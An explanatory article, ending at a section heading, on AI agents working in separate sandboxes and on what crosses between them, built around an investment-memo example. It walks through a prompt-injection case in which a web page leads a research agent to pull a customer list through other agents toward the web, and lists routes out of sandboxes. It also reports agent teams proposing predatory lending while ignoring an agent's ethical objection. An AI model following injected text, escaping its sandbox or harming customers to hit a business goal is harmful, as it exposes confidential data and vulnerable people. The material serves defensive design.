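# Specialised AI agents working in parallel in separate sandboxes, and the security of what they hand to one another

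## How specialised agents in separate sandboxes work together

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. In some recent products, each agent works on its own isolated computer, usually a virtual one in the cloud, and sends its results to the others.

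Suppose an analyst at an investment firm is considering a takeover. The seller has opened a data room, a collection of confidential documents, such as accounts, forecasts, contracts and customer records, that possible buyers may read before they bid. The analyst uploads the documents to an AI product and asks in one request for a memo on whether to buy the company and a financial model to support it. The request goes to an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator passes the work to three subagents, agents that each receive one part of the task with their own instructions, tools and context window (the limited text a model can take into account at one time). The research agent reads the open web, the spreadsheet agent builds the financial model from the data room, and the document agent writes the memo.

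### From the prompt to the finished files

A tool is anything outside the model that it can call, such as a web search, a command on a computer or a query to a database. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how the loop runs at OpenAI. The model only proposes a tool call. Software around the model carries it out, and the output becomes part of the model's input for the next round. The loop ends when the model answers without proposing another call. Many products attach tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs and data.

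The takeover job then goes roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator reads the request and makes a plan. The memo needs market background and figures, and work on both can start at once.
2. The orchestrator starts the subagents and sends each a written assignment. This is the first handoff, the passing of a message, file or subtask from one agent to another. The wording matters. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the company's engineers recall assignments as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which led subagents to misread the task or repeat one another's searches. The spreadsheet agent's assignment might ask for a five-year forecast in Excel, with a source for every figure.
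3. The research agent searches the web from inside its sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It boils down dozens of pages on competitors, similar deals and recent news to a few paragraphs of notes.
4. Meanwhile the spreadsheet agent opens the data room in a different sandbox. It writes a short program to pull out revenue, costs and debt, runs it, and builds a workbook from the results. The workbook is an artefact, meaning a file an agent produces, such as a report, workbook or dataset.
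5. The research agent sends its notes to the document agent, and the spreadsheet agent sends the workbook. The document agent drafts the memo. If a growth rate in the workbook looks wrong, it sends a query back and the spreadsheet agent corrects the formula.
6. The orchestrator collects the memo and the workbook, compares them with the request and returns them to the analyst.

Agents pass on much less in these handoffs than they have read. Wotherspoon and Patel (2026), in *Subagents have arrived in Gemini CLI*, explain that a subagent in Google's command-line agent may run dozens of tool calls and file searches but return a single response to the main agent. This keeps the main agent's context window free. It also means an orchestrator built this way judges the research by its summary, without seeing the web pages behind it.

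Step 4 is common enough to serve as a developer's first exercise. The sample program in OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) gives an agent named "Dataroom Analyst" a small file of annual results (revenue of $124.3 million, up from $98.7 million) and asks it to compare the two years. The instructions tell the agent to use only the files in one folder and to cite them by name. These instructions are a request to the model, but the files and connections that the developer puts in the sandbox determine what the agent can reach.

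### Brightwave's version

Brightwave, which sells AI tools for deal work, offers a product close to the takeover example. It announced the product in *Your Brightwave Agent Now Gets Its Own Computer*, and its *Changelog* (2026) lists sandbox agents from 4 March. Each agent has its own file system, controlled internet access and a workspace that lasts as long as the conversation. The company promises that the sandboxes share no memory or storage and cannot access one another. A research agent passes findings to a document agent while an Excel agent builds the financial model. The three exchange messages "as peers", whereas in older designs each subagent reported only to a parent. An agent that finds a wrong citation, or a formula that refers to the wrong figure, alerts the agent that produced it.

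All of this is Brightwave's description of its own product. The company also says trial customers often use the results with only minor changes, but its announcement includes no error rates or comparison with a single agent.

According to Brightwave's product documentation, *Agents & Outputs*, the document agent handles memos, and the spreadsheet agent adds its sources as cell comments so that an analyst can click through to the original passage. Some outputs wait for the user to approve or reject them. If the user does nothing, the system handles them automatically, so this is a weaker check than "approval" suggests.

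"No shared storage" means that the agents cannot open one another's disks, but they can still draw on the same documents. According to the same announcement, Brightwave gives them direct access to the project's data room and the firm's templates. Brightwave's *Engineering the Compute Foundation for Hyperscale* also describes a common orchestration layer that starts, monitors and communicates with each agent. On 11 April, the company added a setting that lets users choose, for each project, whether agents may browse the web or only reach connected applications. The takeover example has a tighter restriction that differs between agents, since only the research agent reads the web.

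Agents may not make good peers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a defined input and output, and struggle when they treat one another as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy. In one experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options in cases such as hiring or investment. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to single members favoured the right one. Groups running the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although one agent with all the facts was almost always right. A research agent that has found the one fact that invalidates the forecast could similarly fail to press it on the others. Brightwave's agents have narrower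 roles and a fixed product to deliver, so the result may apply to them only in part, but it is a reason not to assume that their peer review works.

Other companies sell similar systems. Perplexity Computer, which the search company Perplexity launched in early 2026, breaks a job into pieces and sends each to a specialised agent. Fortune (2026) reported that the product runs in a locked-down environment in the cloud, away from the user's machine.

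### Why agents came to have their own computers

The context window was one reason for dividing the work. A data room can run to hundreds of documents, and Eugene Vinitsky of New York University says in IBM's *When one AI model isn’t enough* that an agent's performance falls as its input grows and that it can begin to forget things. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent. Looking up an order adds more than 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to that agent's context, nearly all of them useless for diagnosing the customer's problem. A subagent can read the whole order history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. In the takeover job, the spreadsheet agent likewise keeps thousands of ledger lines out of the context of the agent writing the memo. Anthropic also warns that many teams have built several agents where one with better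 instructions would have done as well.

Speed was another reason to divide work among agents. A single agent tends to work through a long job one step at a time. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, a single agent searched slowly, one query after another, and failed to find the answer. A lead agent that split the list among subagents found it. Brightwave had made a similar change before it introduced separate sandboxes. White (2026) announced in *Big Changes Under the Hood* that the company's research agents would run at the same time, for example one each on Apple, Microsoft and Google, with results up to three times faster. In the takeover job, the gain is limited because the web research and the financial model can proceed together, but the document agent cannot finish the memo until it has both.

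Agents came to need their own computers because of a change in how they do office work. An agent asked to analyse a large spreadsheet now tends to write a program that reads it, because pasting the whole table into the context window is expensive and the model finds it hard to navigate. The agent needs somewhere to run the program and store intermediate files. Running it also carries risks, since nobody has reviewed the code. Xu and colleagues warn that a container with unrestricted internet access can expose information to outside websites or accidentally access sensitive systems. According to Brightwave, early frameworks ran all the agents inside one process, where they shared memory and files and one agent's failure could affect the rest. A separate sandbox gives each agent a workspace and helps contain its mistakes.

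The design took shape in less than two years. According to *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026), a practitioner's account, developers in December 2024 made up for weak models by chaining together several fragile, narrowly built agents. ClickHouse's *Subagents* explains that the developer fixes the order of a chain beforehand, whereas a parent agent decides during the job which subagents to call. Anthropic described its research system in June 2025, and by July better models had let the practitioner simplify the design to orchestrators and workers. In August, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed products from several companies that ran more than one copy of a model on the same task. By January 2026, in the practitioner's experience, nearly every serious agent had its own temporary virtual machine, and general-purpose agents were replacing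 hand-made specialists. In April, OpenAI added sandboxes to its developer toolkit, with the option of sending subagents to separate ones. In August, Cloudflare's *Preview* (2026) introduced an open-source runtime, the software an agent runs on, that gives every agent its own computer.

The researcher, modeller and writer subagents may well run the same model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and the data they can open. If so, they are specialised only in a limited sense, and using them conflicts little with the move away from specialists. For security, their tools and data matter most, because these determine what an attacker gains by taking control of each agent.

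### What has to cross between the sandboxes

The agents could not do the takeover job if they were completely isolated from one another. The memo needs figures from the data room and facts from the web, so the document agent receives both confidential data and text written by strangers. The agents also need delegated authority. The firm has given the analyst the right to read the data room, and the spreadsheet agent can open it only because the orchestrator has passed on part of that right. Perot and Chen (2026) built a similar small system in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*. Three agents run in separate sandboxes, each with its own set of capabilities, and communicate through one chat server.

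An attacker can try to use those connections through prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in some material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists theft of the user's data and unintended actions with the user's credentials among the possible effects. IBM reports that Gabe Goodhart, one of its architects, said on the *Mixture of Experts* podcast that nothing stops someone from hiding such instructions in a web page's metadata, which describes the page to software. Brightwave accepts in *How We Defend Against Prompt Injection at Brightwave* that a poisoned document in a deal room or a compromised page in a search result can still reach its agents. In a takeover, the seller chooses what goes into the deal room and has an interest in what the memo concludes.

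A web page could instruct the research agent to ask for the target company's customer list. The research agent's sandbox stops it from opening the data room, as intended, but its notes go to the document agent, which exchanges messages with the spreadsheet agent, which can read the list. If the list comes back along the same route, it reaches the one agent with a connection to the open web. The difficulty is letting the agents pass each other the data and authority the job requires without letting an attacker use the same route.

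## Dividing the work among agents, and what the division gains

The orchestrator can change how it divides the takeover job each time results come back. Anthropic's account of Research, its system for searching the web and a user's connected files, describes how this works in practice and what went wrong in the early versions.

### The orchestrator's loop

The loop begins when Research's lead agent, the orchestrator, plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. The system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens, so the agent could lose its plan mid-job without the saved copy.

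The lead agent also has to decide how many subagents the job needs. Early versions sometimes started 50 of them for a simple query, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The model was bad at judging how much effort a question needed, so the engineers wrote rules into its instructions. A search for a simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison may get two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research gets more than ten subagents.

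Next comes a brief for each subagent, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. The one-line assignment on the semiconductor shortage left most of this out, so one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Fuller briefs for the takeover job might look like this:

| | Research agent | Spreadsheet agent | Document agent |
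|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find competitors' market shares and the prices of similar deals | Forecast revenue, costs and debt for five years | Recommend for or against a bid |
| Output format | Two pages of notes, with a source for every fact | Excel workbook, with a source for every figure | Four-page memo |
| Tools and sources | Web search; company filings before news sites | Data room; a program to extract figures | The notes, the workbook and the firm's template |
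| Boundaries | Leave the target's own accounts alone | Take no figures from the web | Change no figures; send a query instead |

The guidance on sources is there because Anthropic's human testers noticed that early research agents consistently chose websites built to rank high in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. For coding agents, the instructions in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) set even tighter boundaries, requiring the lead to name the exact files that each worker owns and the files that worker must not change.

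Research's lead agent launches three to five subagents at once, and each of them uses three or more tools at the same time. This parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries compared with searching in sequence. The lead agent waits for all the subagents to finish, reads their findings and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it changes its strategy or starts more subagents.

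Once the lead has enough findings, it combines them into a report, and a separate citation agent finds the passage that supports each claim. Parts that are correct on their own can still produce errors when combined. Suppose the research agent gives market growth by calendar year, while the spreadsheet agent forecasts by financial years that end in June. A memo that compares the two growth rates directly will mislead its reader. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* similarly warns leads that a worker's successful test of its own part does not prove that the combined program is correct.

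### Ways of connecting the agents

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways to arrange agents, and recommends that most developers start with an orchestrator and subagents. In that pattern, each subagent stops once it has returned its result. The orchestrator keeps an overall view of the job, but it becomes a bottleneck. For example, if one subagent finds that a company has lost its largest customer, the subagent preparing a financial forecast receives this information only if the orchestrator recognises that it affects the forecast and passes it on.

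In an agent team, the agents stay active across many assignments. They take tasks from a shared queue and build up knowledge of their own area. An investment firm screening fifty possible targets could keep one agent on each industry for weeks. The pattern suits work that divides into independent parts, because the agents can't easily see one another's intermediate findings.

A message bus is a shared channel on which agents publish messages by topic and subscribe to the topics they need. Over a long negotiation, the seller may add documents to the data room every few days. A router could send new accounts to the spreadsheet agent and new contracts to a legal agent, and the firm could add a tax agent later without rebuilding the connections. If the router drops or misclassifies a message, however, the system keeps running with an out-of-date forecast.

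Agents can also coordinate through shared state, meaning a database, folder or document that all of them read and write. This requires no coordinator, and if one agent stops, the others can carry on. But the agents may duplicate work, or answer one another's notes indefinitely without getting closer to a result. Anthropic advises developers to build in a stopping rule from the start, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings.

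The simplest pattern pairs a generator with a verifier. One agent produces a draft, and the other accepts it or returns it with specific objections, up to a maximum number of rounds. A verifier asked only whether the memo is good will tend to approve it. It would be more useful to ask it to compare every figure in the memo with the corresponding cell in the workbook and list the differences.

Products combine these patterns, just as the takeover example uses both an orchestrator and direct messages between subagents. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes subagents within one session, separate sessions that exchange messages, and teams of sessions that Claude starts and supervises.

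Agents seldom settle on a leader when left to organise themselves, so a developer who wants a hierarchy should probably specify one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examined 707 runs in which agents using the Qwen3.8-27B model communicated through a forum, and found only five in which one agent gave most of the instructions throughout. The leader's orders had an effect in one of those five runs, where a teammate's submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes after the leader told it to wait. That team still finished only fourth out of ten on its problem.

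### The longest chain sets the time

Suppose that in the takeover job planning takes 2 minutes, the web research 20, the spreadsheet 15, the memo 12 and the final combining 5. The total depends on which steps have to wait for others:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Each step follows the last | 2 + 20 + 15 + 12 + 5 | 54 |
| Research, spreadsheet and memo all run at once | 2 + 20 + 5 | 27 |
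| The memo waits for the research | 2 + 20 + 12 + 5 | 39 |

The work could finish in 27 minutes only if the memo used nothing from the research, so 39 minutes is the realistic figure. Starting the memo only once the workbook is also ready adds no time, because the workbook is finished at minute 17, before the research notes arrive at minute 22.

In general, the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest determines the total time. A step's finishing time is its own duration plus the latest finishing time among the steps it depends on. The memo therefore finishes at 12 + max(22, 17) = 34 minutes, and combining brings the total to 39. A spreadsheet agent that worked twice as fast would save nothing. Splitting the research among four subagents that each need 5 minutes would save only 5 minutes, because the memo would then have to wait for the spreadsheet. Corrections can lengthen the chain.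 If the document agent finds a wrong formula and has to stop for 4 minutes while the spreadsheet agent fixes it, the job takes 43 minutes.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats the coordination of coding agents as a scheduling problem. Its planner gives the agents separate parts of a program and uses the dependencies between those parts to decide the order in which their work is merged. This is meant to prevent clashes, whereas a monitor can only warn an agent after one has happened.

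The calculation so far assumes that each agent hands over its work only when it has finished. In Research's 2025 design, the lead similarly waited for its subagents to finish. It could not redirect them while they ran, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and one slow search could block the whole system. In asynchronous work, agents pass on partial results and continue. The research agent might send its notes on competitors at minute 12, so that the document agent could draft the market section while the research went on. If that section were half of the document agent's 12 minutes of work, the memo would be ready at minute 28 and the whole job at minute 33. But if later research contradicts the early notes, the document agent has to rewrite the section, and an error in those notes has more time to spread.

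In tests that the AI company Cohere published in October 2026, a coding team whose lead agent continued with its own part while the workers ran finished 19.5% sooner than one whose lead waited, according to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*. The two teams' scores were almost the same.

A much larger job also followed the rule about the longest chain. In an experiment that Anthropic published on 9 November 2026, 1,000 agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. According to ixbt.com's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), one lead directed 999 helpers, each with its own virtual machine. The lead spent the first ten minutes setting up a shared database for assignments, plans and notes. After about half an hour, it set aside 47 statements that the helpers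 considered too hard and moved almost all the helpers to the remaining ten. They proved those ten in about 70 minutes.

The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, a hard result, delayed the end of the job. The lead assigned about 750 agents to it, and they divided it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and the complete proof passed its check 18 minutes later. An earlier attempt with dozens of agents had taken 11 days and used three times as many output tokens. The larger team also had a new model and 47 lemmas (auxiliary results) from the earlier work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding agents.

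Anthropic's general guide to multi-agent systems says they often take longer than a single agent because they do much more computation in total. The 90% time saving in Research is relative to running the same searches in sequence. The guide says the main benefit of running agents in parallel is thoroughness.

### What the extra tokens buy

Running agents in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of work. Every subagent needs its own copy of the background, and the agents also use tokens to write to one another and summarise results. In Anthropic's 2025 data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Epoch AI used the ratio of these figures to put a multi-agent system's usage at 3.75 times that of a single agent. Anthropic's later guide gives a range of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks.

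On Anthropic's internal test, a Research team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The advantage was greatest on questions that call for many independent searches. The test used 2025 models, and the two sides did not use the same number of tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens.

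Researchers at Stanford University tested this by comparing a single agent with five team designs on the same computing budget. They used two tests of multi-step reasoning and four models. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the single agent almost always matched or beat the best team. Teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, and gained more when the underlying model was weaker. The tests involved only reasoning about text, without tools, so the results apply more to writing the memo than to searching the web.

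The advantage on web research may also have shrunk as models improved. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents raised its BrowseComp result by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The 90.2% gain came from a different test, so the two figures don't measure a decline directly. They do fit a broader finding in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) that coordination added less and less once a single agent already did well on a task. That Google study covered 260 configurations on six tests of agents. It held tools, prompts and computing budgets constant, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a coordinator, agents that communicate as peers, and a mixture.

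Teams were at a disadvantage on tasks that rely heavily on tools. Building a financial model takes many tool calls, which is a reason to leave the spreadsheet to one agent. Errors tended to spread further in designs without central checking than in those with a coordinator. This supports having the orchestrator check the finished work, even when the agents also review one another.

### Exploring code and writing it

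Software allows more detailed tests, because developers can count flaws or run a finished program. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents had the same instructions but separate virtual machines. They coordinated on a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. The group, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents without a forum found 21 using 6.5 million.

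The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core code, while the group could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core. If only flaws in the core are counted, the group's rate falls to about 5, which Anthropic calls comparable to 3. Some of the group's advantage therefore came from choosing where to look, which a single agent could also have been allowed to do. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, and the independent agents found 9 that the much larger group missed.

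An agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another agent's search, but in a second experiment the agents depended on one another. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, again with a virtual machine each, a forum and a shared code repository. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the proposed code changes became part of the game, and the drop was steepest for the older models. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few, often because the changes conflicted.

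Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping each agent to its own files, while Sonnet 5 agents merged their work even though they shared files. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference. Better merging did not produce a better product. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds that people could not play at.

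Cohere's tests help distinguish the gains from exploring from the gains from writing. Its agents had to recreate 200 programs that they could run but whose code they could not read. A single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average, and a team passed 61.8%. When Cohere told both to investigate and plan, then write, then check, the scores rose to 57.7% and 63.1%. These instructions cut the team's lead by almost half. The teams cost 4 to 7 times as much as the single agent.

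Most of the remaining benefit came from the investigation. A team that used workers only to investigate and plan, and left the writing and checking to the lead, scored 63.6% and cost $249 for all 200 programs. Using workers at every stage scored 63.2% and cost $510. Each investigating worker ran the original program about seven times, so more workers gave the lead more information about the program's behaviour. Adding workers to the code-writing stage just divided the plan into smaller pieces, and the score fell slightly with more than four of them.

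Cheaper models were often good enough as investigators. Cohere kept the strong model as lead and switched the investigators to Luna, a much cheaper model. The team scored 60.5%, achieving nearly half of the all-Sol team's improvement over a single agent for 14% of the additional cost. This suggests using cheaper agents to read widely and a strong one to write the memo in the takeover job, although recreating a program is very different from valuing a company.

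Results differed in a second set of experiments, where agents had to fill in missing code in 16 Python libraries. Delegating the code-writing worked best in eight of ten team designs. The libraries came with documentation and tests, so the agents had less to discover. A single agent already passed every test on 12 of the 16 libraries, and Cohere treats the result as only suggestive.

More recent models have not made teams clearly worth their extra cost. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, showed a statistically significant difference in score. Buyers could instead spend the extra money on letting one agent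 reason for longer.

Developers may improve on this by training agents to cooperate. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that such training would replace hand-written roles. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that by October 2026, OpenAI was sometimes training its models alongside other agents and giving them tools to message one another. Results from models without that training may underestimate what later teams can do.

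### Judgement in business tasks

The takeover memo has to make a recommendation as well as gather facts. A study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS tested work closer to that, comparing single agents with teams on ten simulated consulting tasks and two software tasks. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports that the teams scored higher on the business goal in all 12 tasks, and lower on ethics.

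In one task, a bank wanted to raise its margins through new loans. A single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and it proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents designed a strategy aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The researchers attribute the difference to the division of work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as gathering information or calculating projections, did not consider the whole problem. When one agent did raise an ethical concern, others ignored its emails or left it out of later conversations. The gap between the team and the single agent depends on the model, and was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

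A takeover team could fail in a similar way. The spreadsheet agent might enter the savings from closing a factory as a favourable number while the research agent reports that the factory is its town's largest employer, and neither has the job of connecting the two. In separate work that Infobae also describes, researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams performed worse than their most capable member, even when they knew who the expert was. The teams tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. If one agent is better at valuation than the others, the team should not average its estimate with theirs.

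### The case for fewer agents

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that most developers should avoid such systems. He published it the day before Anthropic described Research. He argues from two principles, that agents should share their context and that every action carries unstated decisions. In the takeover job, the spreadsheet agent might treat the cost of a reorganisation as a yearly expense while the document agent calls it a one-off, because neither brief covers the question and each agent decides alone. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), a summary of a discussion with Yan, adds that details get lost when agents pass context along.

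Ten months later, Yan had partly changed his mind. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now uses several agents successfully when only one of them writes and the others advise. A separate reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each code change that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these are severe. The reviewer works best when it has not seen the writer's context, because it then questions choices that the writer took for granted. This qualifies Yan's first principle, since sharing the writer's full context with the reviewer would remove that benefit. An inexpensive option for the analyst is to have one agent do the takeover job and a fresh agent check it.

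Cognition also runs manager agents that divide larger tasks among other agents. Yan reports that the managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrote them as if their subagents could see what they saw. Yan still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction", and thinks large demonstrations work because a simple test can show whether the result is right.

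That observation fits later successes. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how the coding company Cursor had agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Some agents only planned and others only wrote code, and they recorded their decisions in shared design documents. Every version of the new system passed every test in a suite of millions of database queries, whereas Cursor's previous system got stuck in conflicting edits. Similarly, Lean could check the Fermat proof. A program can check some parts of a takeover workbook, such as whether the balance sheet balances, but not whether the firm should buy the company.

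Anthropic, which sells the models that many of these teams run on, has also become more cautious about using subagents. *Building agents* (2026), published in October, advises companies to fold unneeded subagents back into one agent. Many companies had let each department build its own subagent, until the system resembled the organisation chart. The single agent it recommends sees short descriptions of its tools and specialist instructions, and loads the full versions only when it needs them. Anthropic found that this design frequently produced better results than subagents across several companies' systems, often with lower costs and shorter delays. The Japanese edition, *エージェントの構築* (2026), mentions one customer whose single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system.

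The evidence behind this advice is thin. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, points out that Anthropic does not name the customers and that its article also promotes its own migration tools. In one of Anthropic's examples, merging a support system's agents made the system faster but broke a step. The main agent answered a question about a delivery date itself instead of asking the shipping specialist to look it up, as it would have done before.

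Anthropic recommends reserving subagents for three situations: when a single agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills up, when tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts that aren't needed afterwards, and when one agent struggles with too many tools or contradictory instructions. In an earlier guide, it also advises developers to divide work by the information each part needs rather than by type of activity. In one experiment with a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

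The two sides have mostly studied different tasks. Teams do best at wide web searches, hunting for flaws, exploring an unfamiliar program, and mathematics that a computer can check. The evidence against them comes from studies of reasoning from a fixed text, code whose parts depend on one another, and customer service. The takeover job contains both kinds of work. The web research and the data-room work need different information and can proceed separately, so dividing them makes sense by Anthropic's test. The memo depends on both, so a separate document agent is harder to justify. The orchestrator could write the memo itself, as the lead did in Cohere's cheaper teams.

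None of these tests measured security. A single agent that can search the web and open the data room might produce an equally good memo for a fraction of the tokens, but it would have access to both the seller's confidential files and the internet. Anthropic's October article still lists separate permissions among the benefits of subagents. An investment firm might reasonably pay for two agents even when one could write the memo, provided that the boundary between them is secure.

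## What a sandbox separates and what the agents still share

The main benefit an investment firm gets from separate agents is a smaller blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach after taking over one component. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. According to the company, better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain access to more systems. How much separate agents limit that damage depends on what separates them, and product documentation uses "isolated" for anything from a fresh conversation to a machine with its own operating system.

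### From a separate context to a separate machine

A separate context window is the weakest of these arrangements, and it is not a security boundary. It keeps what one agent has read out of another agent's input, but each agent then needs its own briefing, which uses more tokens. The context window holds only what the model has read so far, and the agent's tools determine what it can read next. If the research agent and the spreadsheet agent work on the same disk, the research agent can open the data room with an ordinary file command. Some subagents don't even start with an empty context. In Claude Code, a "forked" subagent inherits the whole conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation.

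Separate working folders solve a different problem, which is agents accidentally overwriting one another's files. Claude Code uses worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project managed by the version-control program Git. Two agents can then edit the same file at once, but someone has to merge their versions later. A working folder is only where an agent starts, though. The agent can still open a file elsewhere on the disk by giving its full path, unless another rule forbids it.

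The operating system can supply such a rule. It runs every program under a user account with certain rights, and additional tools can narrow those rights for one program and everything it starts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux for this purpose. Commands can write only inside the workspace and have no network access by default. These limits sometimes block legitimate work until the user allows an exception. The protection fails if the agent has administrator rights, if there is a flaw in the kernel (the core of the operating system, which enforces the rules), or if the rules are too loose. For example, a ban on writing outside the workspace does not stop an agent from reading there.

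OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes these technical limits from an approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask the user before it acts. Approvals were weak protection in Claude Code, which originally asked users to confirm each write, shell command and network connection. Users agreed to about 93% of the requests. Adding the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, which may make users read the remaining ones.

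An agent running in a container sees only the files, processes and network connections that the operator has put there. Containers start quickly and need little memory because they all use the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. The shared kernel is also their main weakness, because a flaw in it can let a program out of its container. A configuration that gives the container too many rights can do the same. From the host, an attacker could reach every other agent's container.

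gVisor, an open-source program from Google, reduces the contact between a container and the host's kernel. When a program wants to open a file or send data, it makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call. gVisor intercepts these calls and handles most of them itself, so only a narrow set of requests reaches the host. In the three-agent system that Perot and Chen built, one agent runs as root, the administrator account, inside its sandbox, but this gives it no administrator rights on the host. Brightwave uses gVisor for each agent's sandbox, and Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs in its web chat.

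gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, and some software needs changes to run on it. Perot and Chen, for instance, had to assign fixed network addresses to one group of containers, because the usual method by which containers find one another by name did not work. To reach the host, an attacker would generally need a flaw in gVisor and another in the host, or a careless configuration.

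A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor, with help from the processor, divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. An attacker who takes over the kernel in a virtual machine controls only that machine, and needs another flaw in the hypervisor or in the virtual disks and network cards to get out. Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because the expected users are less able than programmers to judge whether a shell command is safe. The analyst in the takeover example is probably such a user. Anthropic later moved the loop that calls the model out of the virtual machine to make the product more reliable, but code still runs inside.

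Conventional virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) describes how Perplexity reduced both problems. Its platform, SPACE, runs every task in a Firecracker microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that Amazon Web Services developed to start in a fraction of a second. SPACE can save a session's memory and files as often as once a minute and keep them for up to a week. In one week in July 2026 it created more than 1.25 million sandboxes, so giving each agent its own virtual machine now looks practical.

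Developers can also avoid starting sandboxes before an agent needs them. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic first put the model's control loop and the sandbox in one container, so every session had to wait for the container before the model could begin. After Anthropic moved the loop outside and started containers only on demand, the median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60%. In the takeover job, the orchestrator could plan the work with no sandbox running.

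### How well sandboxes have held

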